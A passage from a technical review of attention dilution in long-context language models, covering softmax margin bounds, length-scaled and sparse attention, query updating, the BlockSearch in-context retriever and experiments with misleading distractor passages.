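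That length can be very large. In the best case, one token scores at the top of the range and all the others score at the bottom. The margin formula then gives the top token at least half the attention among up to $e^{\delta}$ distractors. Veličković and colleagues measured the range of scores in two Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In Gemma 2B, the average range was 5.7 points, enough for about 300 distractors, and the widest was 14.8, enough for 2.6 million. The widest in Gemma 7B was 32.7, enough for over 100 trillion. These figures come from a single file, and a wide range doesn't mean that the needed token is at the top of it. Still, the theorem alone doesn't rule out sharp attention at the lengths people use.

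### Sufficient and necessary margins

*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a score-dilution lemma for a single attention head. If at least $m$ distractors score no more than $\Delta$ below the needed token, that token's weight is at most $1/(1 + m e^{-\Delta})$. The weight therefore goes to zero if a fixed fraction of the tokens stays that close as the context grows.

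Their other lemma concerns a text of $T$ tokens. If the needed token outscores every other token by at least

$$\ln\frac{(T-1)(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon},$$

its weight is at least $1-\varepsilon$. This margin is always sufficient. It is necessary only in the worst case, when every distractor scores as high as the margin allows. If most distractors score far lower, the closest ones can come much nearer without doing much harm.

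Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, derive a necessary margin from the highest distractor score. They assume that the $N$ distractor scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the needed token's score is at most $\gamma$. They also assume that the model answers correctly with probability at most $a_0$ when the needed token's weight is below some threshold $\rho$. Without extra scaling of the scores, the accuracy is then at most

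$$a_0 + (1-a_0)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma + \ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}{\sigma}\right)^{N},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The proof needs only one distractor. If any distractor scores above $\gamma + \ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, it pushes the needed token's weight below $\rho$ without help from the others. The power of $N$ is the chance that none of them scores that high.

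With a threshold of one half, the logarithm is zero. Suppose $\sigma$ is 1, the needed token scores 4, and the model is always wrong when the weight is below the threshold. Accuracy is then at most 97% with 1,000 distractors, 73% with 10,000 and 4% with 100,000. To keep accuracy at a fixed level above $a_0$, $\gamma$ has to grow roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$.

This requirement looks weaker than $\ln N$ partly because Ghaffari and colleagues measure $\gamma$ from the average distractor, while Bansal and colleagues measure their margin from the highest one. The extreme-value bound also leaves out the combined weight of the distractors that score below the needed token.

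### When the sum matters and when the maximum does

For normally distributed scores, we can work out which of the two sets the requirement. The average of $e^{s}$ for one distractor is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, so the exponentials of $N$ distractors add up to about $N e^{\sigma^2/2}$. The needed token gets half the attention if its exponential matches that sum, which takes a score of

$$\ln N + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}.$$

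The highest distractor scores roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, while a token needs a score of about $\ln N + \sigma^2/2$ to match the distractors' combined weight in the softmax denominator. The second expression is larger by exactly $\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{2\ln N} - \sigma\right)^2$. When $\sigma$ is well below $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, a token can therefore outscore every distractor and still get little attention. The table shows this for 128,000 distractors, using the median of the highest score, which is $4.4\sigma$ at this size.

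| Standard deviation of distractor scores | Score needed for half the attention | Typical highest distractor | Weight of a token that ties with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.8 | 0 | 0.00001 |
| 1 | 12.3 | 4.4 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 16.3 | 13.2 | 0.04 |

Most of the sum comes from distractors that score near $\sigma^2$. With a standard deviation of 2, these score about 4, and there are thousands of them. With a standard deviation of 6, they would have to score about 36, but the highest of 128,000 distractors typically reaches only 26. The formula for the sum then fails, because the average it uses depends on scores that almost never occur. Instead, a handful of top distractors make up most of the denominator, and the needed token has to outscore them. The change happens around $\sigma = \sqrt{2\ln N}$, which is 3.7 for a thousand distractors and 5.3 for a million.

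Dilution therefore determines the required margin when the distractors have similar scores, and the need to outrank the highest distractor determines it when their scores vary widely. Sharpening multiplies all the scores by a constant, which also multiplies their standard deviation and moves a head from the first case towards the second. Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and the needed token scores 6, which is above the typical maximum for the distractors. Its weight among 128,000 distractors is 0.002, and tripling all the scores raises it to 0.85. A needed token that scores 4 has about four distractors above it on average, so sharpening alone can't give it a large weight.

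The best amount of sharpening also depends on how the scores are distributed. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case where every token has a similarity of 1 to itself and $\rho$ to each of the others. If a factor $\beta$ multiplies the similarities, the denominator is $e^{\beta} + (n-1)e^{\rho\beta}$. The two terms are equal when $\beta(1-\rho) = \ln(n-1)$, which is the margin formula again, so $\beta$ has to grow as $\log n$. Each token averages over the whole text if $\beta$ is smaller than this, and attends only to itself if $\beta$ is larger. For independent normal scores, the paper derives $\sqrt{\log n}$ instead, which agrees with the calculation above.

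Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive a third law in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*. They place the keys at random on a sphere in $d$ dimensions and ask when the softmax can separate those closest to a fixed query. As the text grows, more keys land near the query and the gaps between the best scores shrink, so the factor has to grow as $n^{2/(d-1)}$. They read the different laws as evidence that the right scaling depends on the geometry of the competing scores. Their model doesn't specify which token is needed, so it only shows when a head can single out its closest key, which may be a distractor.

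### Multiplying scores by the logarithm of the length

If the required margin grows as $\ln N$, a simple remedy is to make the scores grow at the same rate. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies them by $s\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and each head learns its own $s$:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{(s \ln n)\, s_i}}{\sum_j e^{(s\ln n)\, s_j}} = \frac{n^{s\, s_i}}{\sum_j n^{s\, s_j}}.$$

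If a token leads all the others by a gap $g$, their terms in the softmax denominator now add up to about $n \cdot n^{-sg} = n^{1-sg}$ times its own. If $g$ is larger than $1/s$, this total shrinks as the text grows and the token's weight approaches 1. If all the scores lie within $1/s$ of each other, every weight still goes to zero, so the head can also spread its attention.

In the earlier example, a needed token that scored 5 points above 1,000 distractors got a weight of 0.13. With $s = 0.43$, its weight rises to more than 0.999. A needed token that scores below a distractor gets less weight than before, as it does with any sharpening.

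Nakanishi chose the logarithm after an experiment in which a model with 162 million parameters learned a separate multiplier for each context size from 1 to 1,024 tokens. The learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve. In *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models*, Gao, Spratling and Gionfrida (2026) credit the idea of logarithmic scaling to earlier work from 2021 and 2022. Chen and colleagues list Qwen among the models that scale scores by $\log n$, and say that YaRN, a method for extending context windows, uses $(\log n)^2$.

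Nakanishi then trained models on texts of 1,024 tokens and tested whether they could recall a seven-digit number from much longer texts. The model with Scalable-Softmax did this fairly accurately up to about ten times the training length, while the ordinary model failed beyond short texts. At 8,000 tokens, the ordinary model's heads gave the number almost no attention. Switching to Scalable-Softmax late in training or afterward helped, but much less than using it from the start.

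This comparison probably overstates the effect of dilution. Before the tests, Nakanishi changed a setting of the rotary position embeddings by a factor of 50 without retraining. The change made the ordinary model worse even on short texts, where dilution was no greater than in training. Scalable-Softmax may have helped partly by making the model more robust to that change.

Veličković and colleagues' adaptive temperature sharpens a head's attention weights when they are too spread out, instead of basing the sharpening on context length. They trained a single head to find the largest of up to 16 items. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% with 16 items to 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Adaptive temperature raised the last two figures to only 57.7% and 14.0%, probably because the wrong item often had the highest score in large sets. Gemma 2B gained more, improving on nearly all of 30 algorithmic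 tasks, but only when the researchers fine-tuned it with adaptive temperature in place. They call the method ad hoc and say that their theorem still applies to it.

### Giving distractors a weight of exactly zero

The softmax gives every token some weight. Entmax, an alternative, subtracts a threshold and sets anything negative to zero:

$$a_i = \big[(\alpha-1)s_i - \tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

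The threshold $\tau$ makes the weights add up to one, and $\alpha$ controls how many tokens get zero weight. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding a token with a low enough score leaves all the other weights unchanged, which is impossible with softmax.

The required margin then stops growing. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the value that Vasylenko and colleagues use, a token that leads every other by at least 2 points gets all the attention, whatever the context length. With a smaller lead $g$, its weight never falls below $g^2/4$. To see why, write the leader's weight as $x^2$. Each distractor $g$ points behind gets $(x - g/2)^2$ if $x$ exceeds $g/2$ and nothing otherwise. If $x$ were below $g/2$, all the distractors would get nothing and the weights would add up to less than one. The drawback is that entmax gives no weight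 to any token that trails the leader by 2 points or more.

Entmax can also remove useful tokens. The range of normally distributed scores widens as the text grows, so more of these tokens may fall below the threshold. In ASEntmax, Vasylenko and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by a factor that depends on a power of $\log n$. Each head computes the exponent from the current query, and it can be negative, which softens the attention in longer texts.

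They compared the accuracy of these methods on two kinds of retrieval. Small models learned to look up values by their keys in sequences of 64 tokens, and language models with 420 million parameters, trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, had to find a fact in a longer text.

| Method | Key lookup, 16,384 tokens | Key lookup, 65,536 tokens | Simple fact search, 16,000 tokens | Harder fact search, 8,000 tokens |
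|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2% | 3.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Scalable-Softmax | 90.6% | 26.7% | 75.2% | 14.8% |
| Entmax | 66.8% | 9.3% | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| ASEntmax | 99.0% | 95.3% | 97.4% | 25.4% |

Plain entmax did about as badly as the softmax on the simple search, so exact zeros alone weren't enough. ASEntmax, which combines entmax with length scaling, did much better, but it still failed on most of the harder searches at only four times the training length. In a separate experiment, Vasylenko and colleagues let each head learn its own multiplier for each length. The learned patterns differed greatly between heads, and a plain logarithm fitted many of them poorly.

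Gao and colleagues remove weak competitors after normalizing. In most rows of the attention matrix, their method subtracts the row's average from each weight, sets negative results to zero, raises the rest to a power, and rescales them to add up to one. Combined with a replacement for the exponential and a length factor, this kept a GPT-2-sized model's loss nearly constant at up to 16 times its training length.

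### Updating the queries for one text

Sharpening preserves the order of the scores. Bansal and colleagues change the queries instead, which can also reorder them. Their method works like this:

1. Run the model once over the long text and store all the keys and values.
2. Pick a random span of 128 tokens and compute the usual next-token loss on it, using the stored keys and values.
3. Adjust only the matrices that produce the queries, and repeat from step 2, for 32 updates in total.
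4. Answer the question with the adjusted model.

They justify this with the gradient of $-\log a_j$ with respect to the query, where $j$ is the needed token. A small step against that gradient moves the query towards $k_j$ and away from the attention-weighted average key. This raises the needed token's score relative to the attention-weighted average score. But the method doesn't train on that loss, because the needed token isn't known in advance. It trains on predicting random parts of the text, so only experiments can show whether the needed token's weight rises.

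Bansal and colleagues compared updating the queries with letting the model write about 8,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, which takes about as much computation. Qwen3-8B scored 30% on questions about code repositories when it answered directly, 44% with the extra reasoning and 52% with updated queries. They argue that reasoning tokens can't recover a diluted fact, because a head's output at a reasoning token contains the needed value vector only in proportion to the attention weight it gets there. This is true for one head, but a reasoning token has its own query, which may match the needed key better than the original query did.

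They also measured Qwen3-4B's attention on the relevant tokens, averaged over all layers and heads, while the model looked for an error in a list of bank transactions.

| Length in tokens | Attention, with reasoning | Accuracy, with reasoning | Attention, updated queries | Accuracy, updated queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.46 | 36.0% | 0.42 | 28.0% |
| 2,536 | 0.22 | 6.0% | 0.41 | 14.4% |
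| 9,560 | 0.04 | 1.0% | 0.25 | 8.4% |

Updating the queries preserved much of the attention and helped at the longer lengths, but did worse at 512 tokens. Between the first two rows, accuracy with updated queries fell by half while attention hardly changed. Something other than dilution must explain most of that drop, although Bansal and colleagues call dilution the dominant cause of failure in these tasks.

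### Margins in trained models

Ghaffari and colleagues tested their assumptions on Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B. They hid a sentence with a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 others and took the logarithm of the attention on each distractor sentence. These values had heavier tails than a normal distribution, and at 100 sentences they were not independent. In Llama, the highest standardized value averaged 2.29, 2.63 and 2.96 at the three sizes, close to the 2.45, 2.80 and 3.04 given by $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because that formula overestimates the expected maximum of normal values when $N$ is small. The highest of 20 to 100 normal values averages 1.87 to 2.51, so the strongest distractors in Llama stood out more than the theorem assumes.

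Gemma found the code every time, even among 400 unrelated sentences. Its accuracy fell to 67% when one of 50 distractors was a decoy with the same wording and a different number, to 33% with two decoys, and to 7% with five. The drop may reflect near-ties in score, but it isn't clear evidence of them, because the decoys differed from the true sentence only in the number and nothing indicated which code was right. Random guessing among the matching sentences would be right 50%, 33% and 17% of the time.

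All these theorems describe a single head, or treat the whole model as one retrieval step. A trained model has many heads, and one with a large enough margin may suffice. Earlier layers can also mark a relevant passage so that a later head scores it higher. If $k$ tokens in the passage score equally high, the margin each one needs falls by $\ln k$. Training on longer texts can also produce larger margins, and going from a thousand distractors to a million only doubles the margin a head needs. The dispersion theorem limits fixed weights as the text grows without end, but not what training can achieve at a given length.

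A model can put enough attention on the right passage and still answer incorrectly. Ghaffari and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 lists of 300 records and asked it to answer a question and cite the record it had used. It answered 3 of 240 questions incorrectly, and in all three cases it cited the correct record.

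## A retriever that loses the right document as the corpus grows

The margin formulas describe a single head, so testing whether dilution makes retrieval fail requires a trained model. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Siddharth Gollapudi and colleagues trained BlockSearch, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that takes a collection of documents and a query and outputs the code of the document that answers the query. They trained it with 256 documents at a time and tested it with up to 10,000, which is nearly a million tokens.

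BlockSearch was tested on MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries and passages. Its recall, the share of queries for which its first choice is the right document, fell from 95.8% with 500 documents to 0.2% with 10,000. Gollapudi and colleagues attribute the drop to attention dilution.

### How BlockSearch reads a corpus

BlockSearch puts a random four-digit code before and after each document's text. Earlier systems numbered documents in order, so a model trained with 256 documents would never have seen the number 5,000. A version of BlockSearch that used ordered numbers, and also lacked one of the training losses, scored close to zero by 5,000 documents.

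In BlockSearch, each document's tokens attend only to tokens in the same document, and the query, which comes last, attends to everything. This pattern comes from *Scalable In-context Ranking with Generative Models* (Gupta, You and colleagues, 2025), which found that models fine-tuned to rank documents already attend mostly within each document. BlockSearch also restarts its position numbers at every document and always places the query at position 300, so adding documents never moves the query further from the right document.

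In BlockSearch, the right document's keys and values don't depend on how many other documents there are. If that document loses attention as the corpus grows, the cause must be either the competing tokens or a change in the query.

For the test corpus, Gollapudi and colleagues took 400 queries and collected the right document for each, plus the 24 wrong documents that a larger embedding model rated closest to the query, for a total of 10,000 documents. The smaller corpora contain all 400 right documents and a random selection of the others. On average, a query therefore has 0.25 of its 24 near-matches in the corpus of 500, compared with all 24 in the corpus of 10,000. Because the number of competitors and the number of close competitors increase together, the test alone can't separate their effects.

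### What layer 19 writes

BlockSearch has 28 layers, numbered from zero, with 16 heads each. Gollapudi and colleagues examined the last token of the query, just before the model writes the first digit of the code. With 500 documents, the heads get steadily better between layers 11 and 20 at picking out the right one, and the first digit becomes readable from the model's internal state quite suddenly at layer 19.

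They split the output that layer 19's attention heads add to the residual stream into two vectors. One is the sum of the contributions from the tokens of the right document, and the other is the sum of the contributions from everything else.

| Documents | Length of the right document's part | Length of the rest | Length of the whole output | Right document's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 43.0 | 17.5 | 47.5 | 0.91 |
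| 1,000 | 31.0 | 21.1 | 45.4 | 0.74 |
| 2,500 | 7.6 | 33.6 | 43.0 | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 2.1 | 34.6 | 36.9 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 29.9 | 30.3 | 0.01 |

(These are medians over 100 MS MARCO queries. The lengths of two vectors generally don't add up to the length of their sum.)

As the corpus grows, the right document's share of the output falls from 0.91 to 0.01, but the output as a whole gets only 36% shorter. Content from the wrong documents replaces most of what is lost, with its share rising from 0.28 to 0.87. The share from the documents' first tokens, which act as sinks, rises only from 0.21 to 0.35.

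The split alone doesn't establish dilution. If a single near-match outranked the right document and took almost all the attention, the right document's share would also drop to almost nothing and the output would stay about as long.

A better clue is the median cosine similarity between outputs for different queries, which rose from 0.47 with 500 documents to 0.90 with 10,000. This suggests that attention was spread over thousands of documents, because an average over that many looks much the same whatever the query is. If each query's attention had gone to its own near-match, the outputs should have stayed about as varied as the parts that come from the right documents, whose similarity stayed between 0.30 and 0.36. The sinks probably add to the similarity. A handful of documents that attract every query could also make the outputs similar, but this seems less likely, because the model still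 gave 78 different codes for 100 queries.

### A falling score for an unchanged document

If the added documents score like the ones already there, their number can't explain the whole drop in attention. A right document that starts with 90% of a head's attention would still keep 31% if the number of competing documents grew twentyfold. With 10,000 documents, the right document received 0.18% of layer 19's attention.

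The drop is 7.94 points on a logarithmic scale. Gollapudi and colleagues attribute 3.00 of those points, the natural logarithm of 20, to the size of the corpus and the other 4.94 to a fall in the right document's own score.

The document's keys stay the same as the corpus grows, but the query vector can change because it depends on what the earlier layers read from the corpus. If those layers read mostly wrong documents, layer 19 gets a worse query, and the right document's score can fall. So the falling score is probably a result of competition too, just in earlier layers. The figures don't show whether the right document was diluted or outranked there.

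### Testing the diagnosis

If dilution causes the drop in recall, changing the denominator should restore it. Gollapudi and colleagues tried adding a learned sink, multiplying scores by the logarithm of the corpus size, and keeping only the 256 best documents in the later layers. They also trained a dense retriever from the same base model on the same data. The dense retriever turns the query and each document into one vector each and picks the document whose vector is most similar to the query's.

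The table shows recall with the largest corpora, which have 10,000 documents, or about 8,600 for Natural Questions.

| Model | MS MARCO | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| With a learned sink | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| With scaled scores | 16.5% | 30.3% | 56.8% |
| With a shortlist of 256 | 18.8% | 34.6% | 78.5% |
| With scaled scores and a shortlist | 20.5% | 34.3% | 72.5% |
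| Dense retriever | 20.2% | 39.6% | 79.5% |

(The paper's text gives 17.8% for scaled scores on MS MARCO and 20.0% for the combination.)

The sink hardly helped, as expected from the algebra. A sink only scales down a head's whole output, so the right document's weight relative to the wrong ones stays the same.

The attention sink could still be useful if it turned off the heads that had lost the right document and left on the ones that had found it. But irrelevant tokens draw attention away from the sink as well as from the right document, so with enough documents, even a head that has found nothing stays on.

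The researchers tried to get around this by raising the sink's threshold for larger simulated corpora during training. They disabled the sink when testing the model, so the 2.5% measures how training with a sink changed the rest of the model. The case against sinks therefore depends more on the algebra than on this result.

Scaling the scores by Nakanishi's rule works much better. It raised the right document's share of layer 19's attention from 0.18% to 1.9%, which is still very little but was enough to raise recall on MS MARCO from 0.2% to 16.5%. Some heads may have given the document a far larger share than the layer's overall figure suggests.

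The most informative test is the shortlist, which Gollapudi and colleagues added to BlockSearch without retraining it. At layer 16, the model scores each document by adding up its highest token score from each head. From layer 17 on, the query can attend only to the 256 documents with the highest totals.

The right document made the shortlist for 96% of MS MARCO queries, even with 10,000 documents. In those cases, every excluded document had a lower total than the right one. Excluding them shrank the denominator but couldn't move the right document up the ranking, so the recovery looks like a reversal of dilution. This inference isn't certain, because some of the excluded documents may have outranked the right one in particular heads of later layers.

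Scaling and shortlisting together did about as well as shortlisting alone, slightly better on MS MARCO and worse on HotpotQA. One would expect this if they mostly fix the same problem.

### When no head ranks the right document first

There is also good evidence of outranking. Gollapudi and colleagues checked how often at least one of the 16 heads in layer 19 gave its highest score to a token in the right document. This happened for 98% of MS MARCO queries with 500 documents in the corpus, 51% with 2,500, 33% with 5,000 and 8% with 10,000.

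With 5,000 documents, BlockSearch answered only 18.8% of queries correctly, so for at least 14% of queries some head ranked the right document first but the model still gave the wrong code. Dilution could explain these errors. With 10,000 documents, though, all 16 heads in layer 19 ranked a wrong document first for 92% of queries. For those queries, sharpening the layer's attention would only put more weight on the wrong documents. No other layer did much better. In the best of them, layer 11, at least one head ranked the right document first for 14% of queries.

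It is therefore surprising that the shortlist got 18.8% of these queries right. Either it removed documents that would have outranked the right one in layer 19, or layers 17 and 18 produced a better query because they attended to fewer wrong documents. In the second case, dilution in layers 17 and 18 would have caused wrong documents to outrank the right one in layer 19. I suspect both happened, but testing this would require measuring the rankings again with the shortlist in place.

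This makes it hard to sort the failures into diluted and outranked ones. A document's rank in layer 19 depends on what the model has already read, as well as on how well the document matches the query.

### A retriever with no shared denominator

The dense retriever is a useful comparison because it compares the query with each document separately. Adding documents can't dilute the right document's similarity score, but new documents that are more similar to the query can outrank it.

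The dense retriever's recall on MS MARCO still fell from 95.5% to 20.2%.

| Documents | Near-matches per query | BlockSearch | Dense retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.25 | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 5.25 | 43.8% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 11.5 | 18.8% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 24 | 0.2% | 20.2% |

Both models lose about 20 points as the corpus grows from 500 to 1,000 documents. Dilution isn't needed to explain this part of BlockSearch's decline, although the right document's share of layer 19's output was already falling. The two models' scores diverge only in the larger corpora.

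Dense retrieval normally gets somewhat worse as the corpus grows. *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes* (2020) proves that the chance of retrieving a wrong document increases with the number of documents, and reports that dense retrievers can return randomly generated strings. But the near-matches probably matter more here. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, likewise interprets earlier studies as showing that near-matches limit retrieval at scale more than corpus size does.

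Some answers counted as wrong on MS MARCO may also be right. According to *Hard Negatives or False Negatives* (2022), MS MARCO's annotators marked only one or a very few passages per query as relevant and none as irrelevant. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons*, used language models to recheck the training data and found relevant passages among the supposed negatives in up to 56% of MS MARCO's examples. A test corpus made of the 24 closest passages for every query is likely to contain many relevant passages that were never marked, so a retriever can pick one and have it counted as an error.

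*A Sensitivity Analysis of the MSMARCO Passage Collection* (2021) found that counting more than one passage per query as relevant raises systems' scores but leaves their ranking fairly stable.

### How much of the loss each cause can explain

One rough way to divide the loss is to assume that the dense retriever's decline shows how much a model of this size would lose from outranking alone. The next table compares this decline with BlockSearch's and with what the shortlist recovered, in percentage points between the smallest and largest corpora.

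| Dataset | BlockSearch's decline | Dense retriever's decline | Regained with the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 95.6 | 75.3 | 18.6 |
| Natural Questions | 92.0 | 55.9 | 34.4 |
| HotpotQA | 96.5 | 19.5 | 78.0 |

On each dataset, the last two columns add up to nearly all of BlockSearch's decline. By this estimate, outranking explains about four fifths of the loss on MS MARCO and dilution about one fifth. On HotpotQA, outranking explains about one fifth and dilution about four fifths.

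HotpotQA is much better evidence for Gollapudi and colleagues' diagnosis than MS MARCO, where they did most of their attention-head analysis. Among 10,000 documents, the dense retriever still finds a right document for 79.5% of HotpotQA queries, so the near-matches in that corpus can't be very confusing. BlockSearch finds one for 0.5% of those queries, but for 78.5% when its later layers can attend to only 256 documents.

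The estimate assumes that BlockSearch without dilution would be about as good as the dense retriever, which isn't always true. On LIMIT, a benchmark of short biographies with queries such as "Who likes Joshua Trees?", the dense retriever gets 17.6% right with 46 documents and 2.9% with 10,000. BlockSearch with scaled scores and a shortlist gets 50.1% and 13.5%, probably because it compares individual tokens, while the dense retriever has to fit a person's whole list of likes into one vector. Without either change, BlockSearch drops from 35.4% to 0.1%. Even with both, it loses nearly three quarters of its recall as the corpus grows, so limiting the number of competitors in the later layers doesn't remove the problem.

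Even if BlockSearch found the right document as often as a dense retriever, its storage needs would still make it impractical. Its stored keys and values for 10,000 MS MARCO documents take up about 101 GiB, compared with about 20 MB for the dense retriever's vectors.

### Other models

Gollapudi and colleagues repeated the experiment with SmolLM2-360M, a smaller model from a different family. It did worse from the start, and its recall on MS MARCO fell from 85.3% to zero as the corpus grew. At layer 23, where this model begins to settle on a digit, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.64 to less than 0.01, and the attention output vector became 43% shorter. With 10,000 documents, no head in any layer ranked the right document first for more than 15% of queries. So the pattern isn't limited to one base model, though both models are small and were trained with the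 same recipe.

They also ran the MS MARCO test on Gemini-3-flash, a commercial Google model, without training it for the task. Its recall fell from 95.0% to 16.2%. They take this as a sign that the collapse isn't specific to BlockSearch, but Gemini's results are much closer to the dense retriever's. At 2,500 documents, Gemini scored 52.0%, the dense retriever 52.8% and BlockSearch 43.8%. Near-matches and missing labels could explain most of Gemini's decline without any dilution. Nobody outside Google can inspect its attention weights to check, and Gemini wasn't tested on HotpotQA, where dilution would be easier to see.

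Results from MSA-4B, a model about seven times the size of BlockSearch, suggest that a collapse to zero is avoidable. Its developers trained it on much longer contexts, and it narrows its context before attending to it. With 10,000 documents, it reached 16.0% on MS MARCO and 75.5% on HotpotQA, close to the dense retriever on both.

Choosing documents before attending to them also works at a much larger scale. In *UNREAL*, Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues (2026) use a language model's internal vectors to score short chunks of text, then give the best ones to the same model as a new, short prompt. They applied this to 21 million chunks of Wikipedia. On NoLiMa, a test in which the question shares no keywords with the passage that answers it, the method raised accuracy at 128,000 tokens from 1.0% to 24.8%.

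This is a less specific test of dilution than BlockSearch's shortlist, because a new prompt changes text length and token positions as well as the denominator. Kinderman and colleagues also varied the number of chunks they kept. Accuracy first rose, as the chunks included the needed passage more often, and then fell as they included more distractors.

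## A small share of misleading passages in a long context

In the BlockSearch experiments, larger corpora contained both more documents and more near-matches. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, kept the context length fixed and varied only the share of misleading passages. Accuracy fell steeply as they added the first of these passages and then levelled off. They argue that misleading passages dominate the softmax denominator even when they are a small part of the text.

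### Accuracy as the share grows

Each prompt had a question, a passage that answered it, and enough other passages to fill between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, with the passages in random order. The questions came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require several steps of reasoning.

The hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that BM25, a search method based on shared words, returned for the question. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to check these passages and dropped any that contained the answer. The rest of the context was either easy filler, which repeats sentences like "The grass is green", or random Wikipedia passages. Every passage had about 100–150 tokens.

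The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions that four models answered correctly at 128,000 tokens, with easy filler making up the rest of the context. Each figure comes from 200 questions, so differences of a few points may be noise.

| Share of hard passages | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.5 | 87.0 | 68.0 | 91.5 |
| 1% | 35.0 | 85.5 | 69.0 | 88.0 |
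| 5% | 30.0 | 76.0 | 42.5 | 87.0 |
| 10% | 29.0 | 72.5 | 45.5 | 84.5 |
| 40% | 29.5 | 66.0 | 41.0 | 82.0 |
| 100% | 23.0 | 62.0 | 32.5 | 77.5 |

Gao and colleagues summarise each column with a drop ratio, the fraction of the total accuracy loss that occurs as the share of hard passages rises from 0% to 10%. If every hard passage did the same damage, the ratio would be 0.1. They report 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B on this dataset, but their accuracy table gives 0.63 for that model and 0.58 for Llama-3.1-8B. The other two models have ratios of 0.82 and 0.50, so with either figure for Qwen2.5-7B, about half or more of each model's loss occurs by 10%.

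A small share of a long context can still be a lot of text. A context of 128,000 tokens holds about a thousand passages, so a 10% share of misleading passages is roughly a hundred. The first ten lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by only 1.5 points. At 4,000 tokens, 10% is about three passages, which made no measurable difference to that model's score.

Other experiments find that harder distractors reduce performance more at a fixed context length. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) reports a strong negative correlation between distractor density and performance in a Qwen2.5 model built for a million tokens. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) finds that reasoning models become less accurate and write longer reasoning as distractors get more similar to the question. Ghaffari and colleagues compared four kinds of distractor in contexts of about 20,000 tokens, from unrelated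 filler to records about people with the same surname as the correct person, but did not observe attention scores.

### Why the curve is convex

Suppose all the tokens in the needed passage have the same score in some head. Hard distractor tokens score $\Delta_h$ points lower and filler tokens score $\Delta_e$ points lower. The needed passage has $T_g$ tokens, the distractors have $T_d$, and a share $p$ of the distractor tokens is hard. Dividing every exponential by the needed passage's total gives its attention weight:

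$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)a + pb + c}, \qquad a = \frac{T_d}{T_g}e^{-\Delta_e}, \qquad b = \frac{T_d}{T_g}e^{-\Delta_h}.$$

The term $c$ covers everything else, such as the question and instructions. Gao and colleagues leave $T_g$ out of $a$ and $b$, which doesn't affect the argument for convexity but makes the predicted weights far too small.

Call the denominator $D(p)$. Replacing some filler with hard passages always adds the same amount to $D$ for the same amount of text, at a rate of $b-a$. But the weight is the reciprocal of $D$, so it falls fastest when $D$ is small. Going from 1 to 2 costs half the attention, while going from 10 to 11 costs less than a hundredth. In derivatives,

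$$\alpha'(p) = -\frac{b-a}{D(p)^2} < 0, \qquad \alpha''(p) = \frac{2(b-a)^2}{D(p)^3} > 0.$$

The curve is convex whenever a hard token scores higher than a filler token, even if only slightly. How much of the loss comes early depends on how much the denominator grows overall. If it is $r$ times as large with all hard passages as with none, the fraction of the attention loss that has occurred by share $p$ is

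$$\frac{p\,r}{1 + p(r-1)}.$$

For 58% of the loss to come in the first 10%, $r$ has to be about 12.

### Measured margins

Gao and colleagues measured the margins in retrieval heads, which attend to the passage with the answer and help copy from it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the needed passage scored 7 to 10 points above easy filler and 2 to 3 points above hard passages. The two margins differed by 5.83 points on average. Since $e^{5.83}$ is about 340, they conclude that each hard token adds about 340 times as much to the denominator as a filler token. At a share of 10%, hard passages would then make up 97% of what the distractors add to the denominator.

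The next table applies the formula to these measurements, with a hard margin of 2.5, a needed passage of 125 tokens and $c = 0$. The last column repeats the accuracy on Natural Questions.

| Share of hard passages | Predicted weight on the needed passage | Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 87.0% |
| 1% | 0.48 | 85.5% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 72.5% |
| 100% | 0.012 | 62.0% |

The predicted weight falls much more than accuracy does. The first ten passages cut the weight by 40% but barely change accuracy. Llama may have learned some of the answers in training, which would keep accuracy up when it fails to find the passage. Accuracy may also start to drop only once the weight falls below some threshold.

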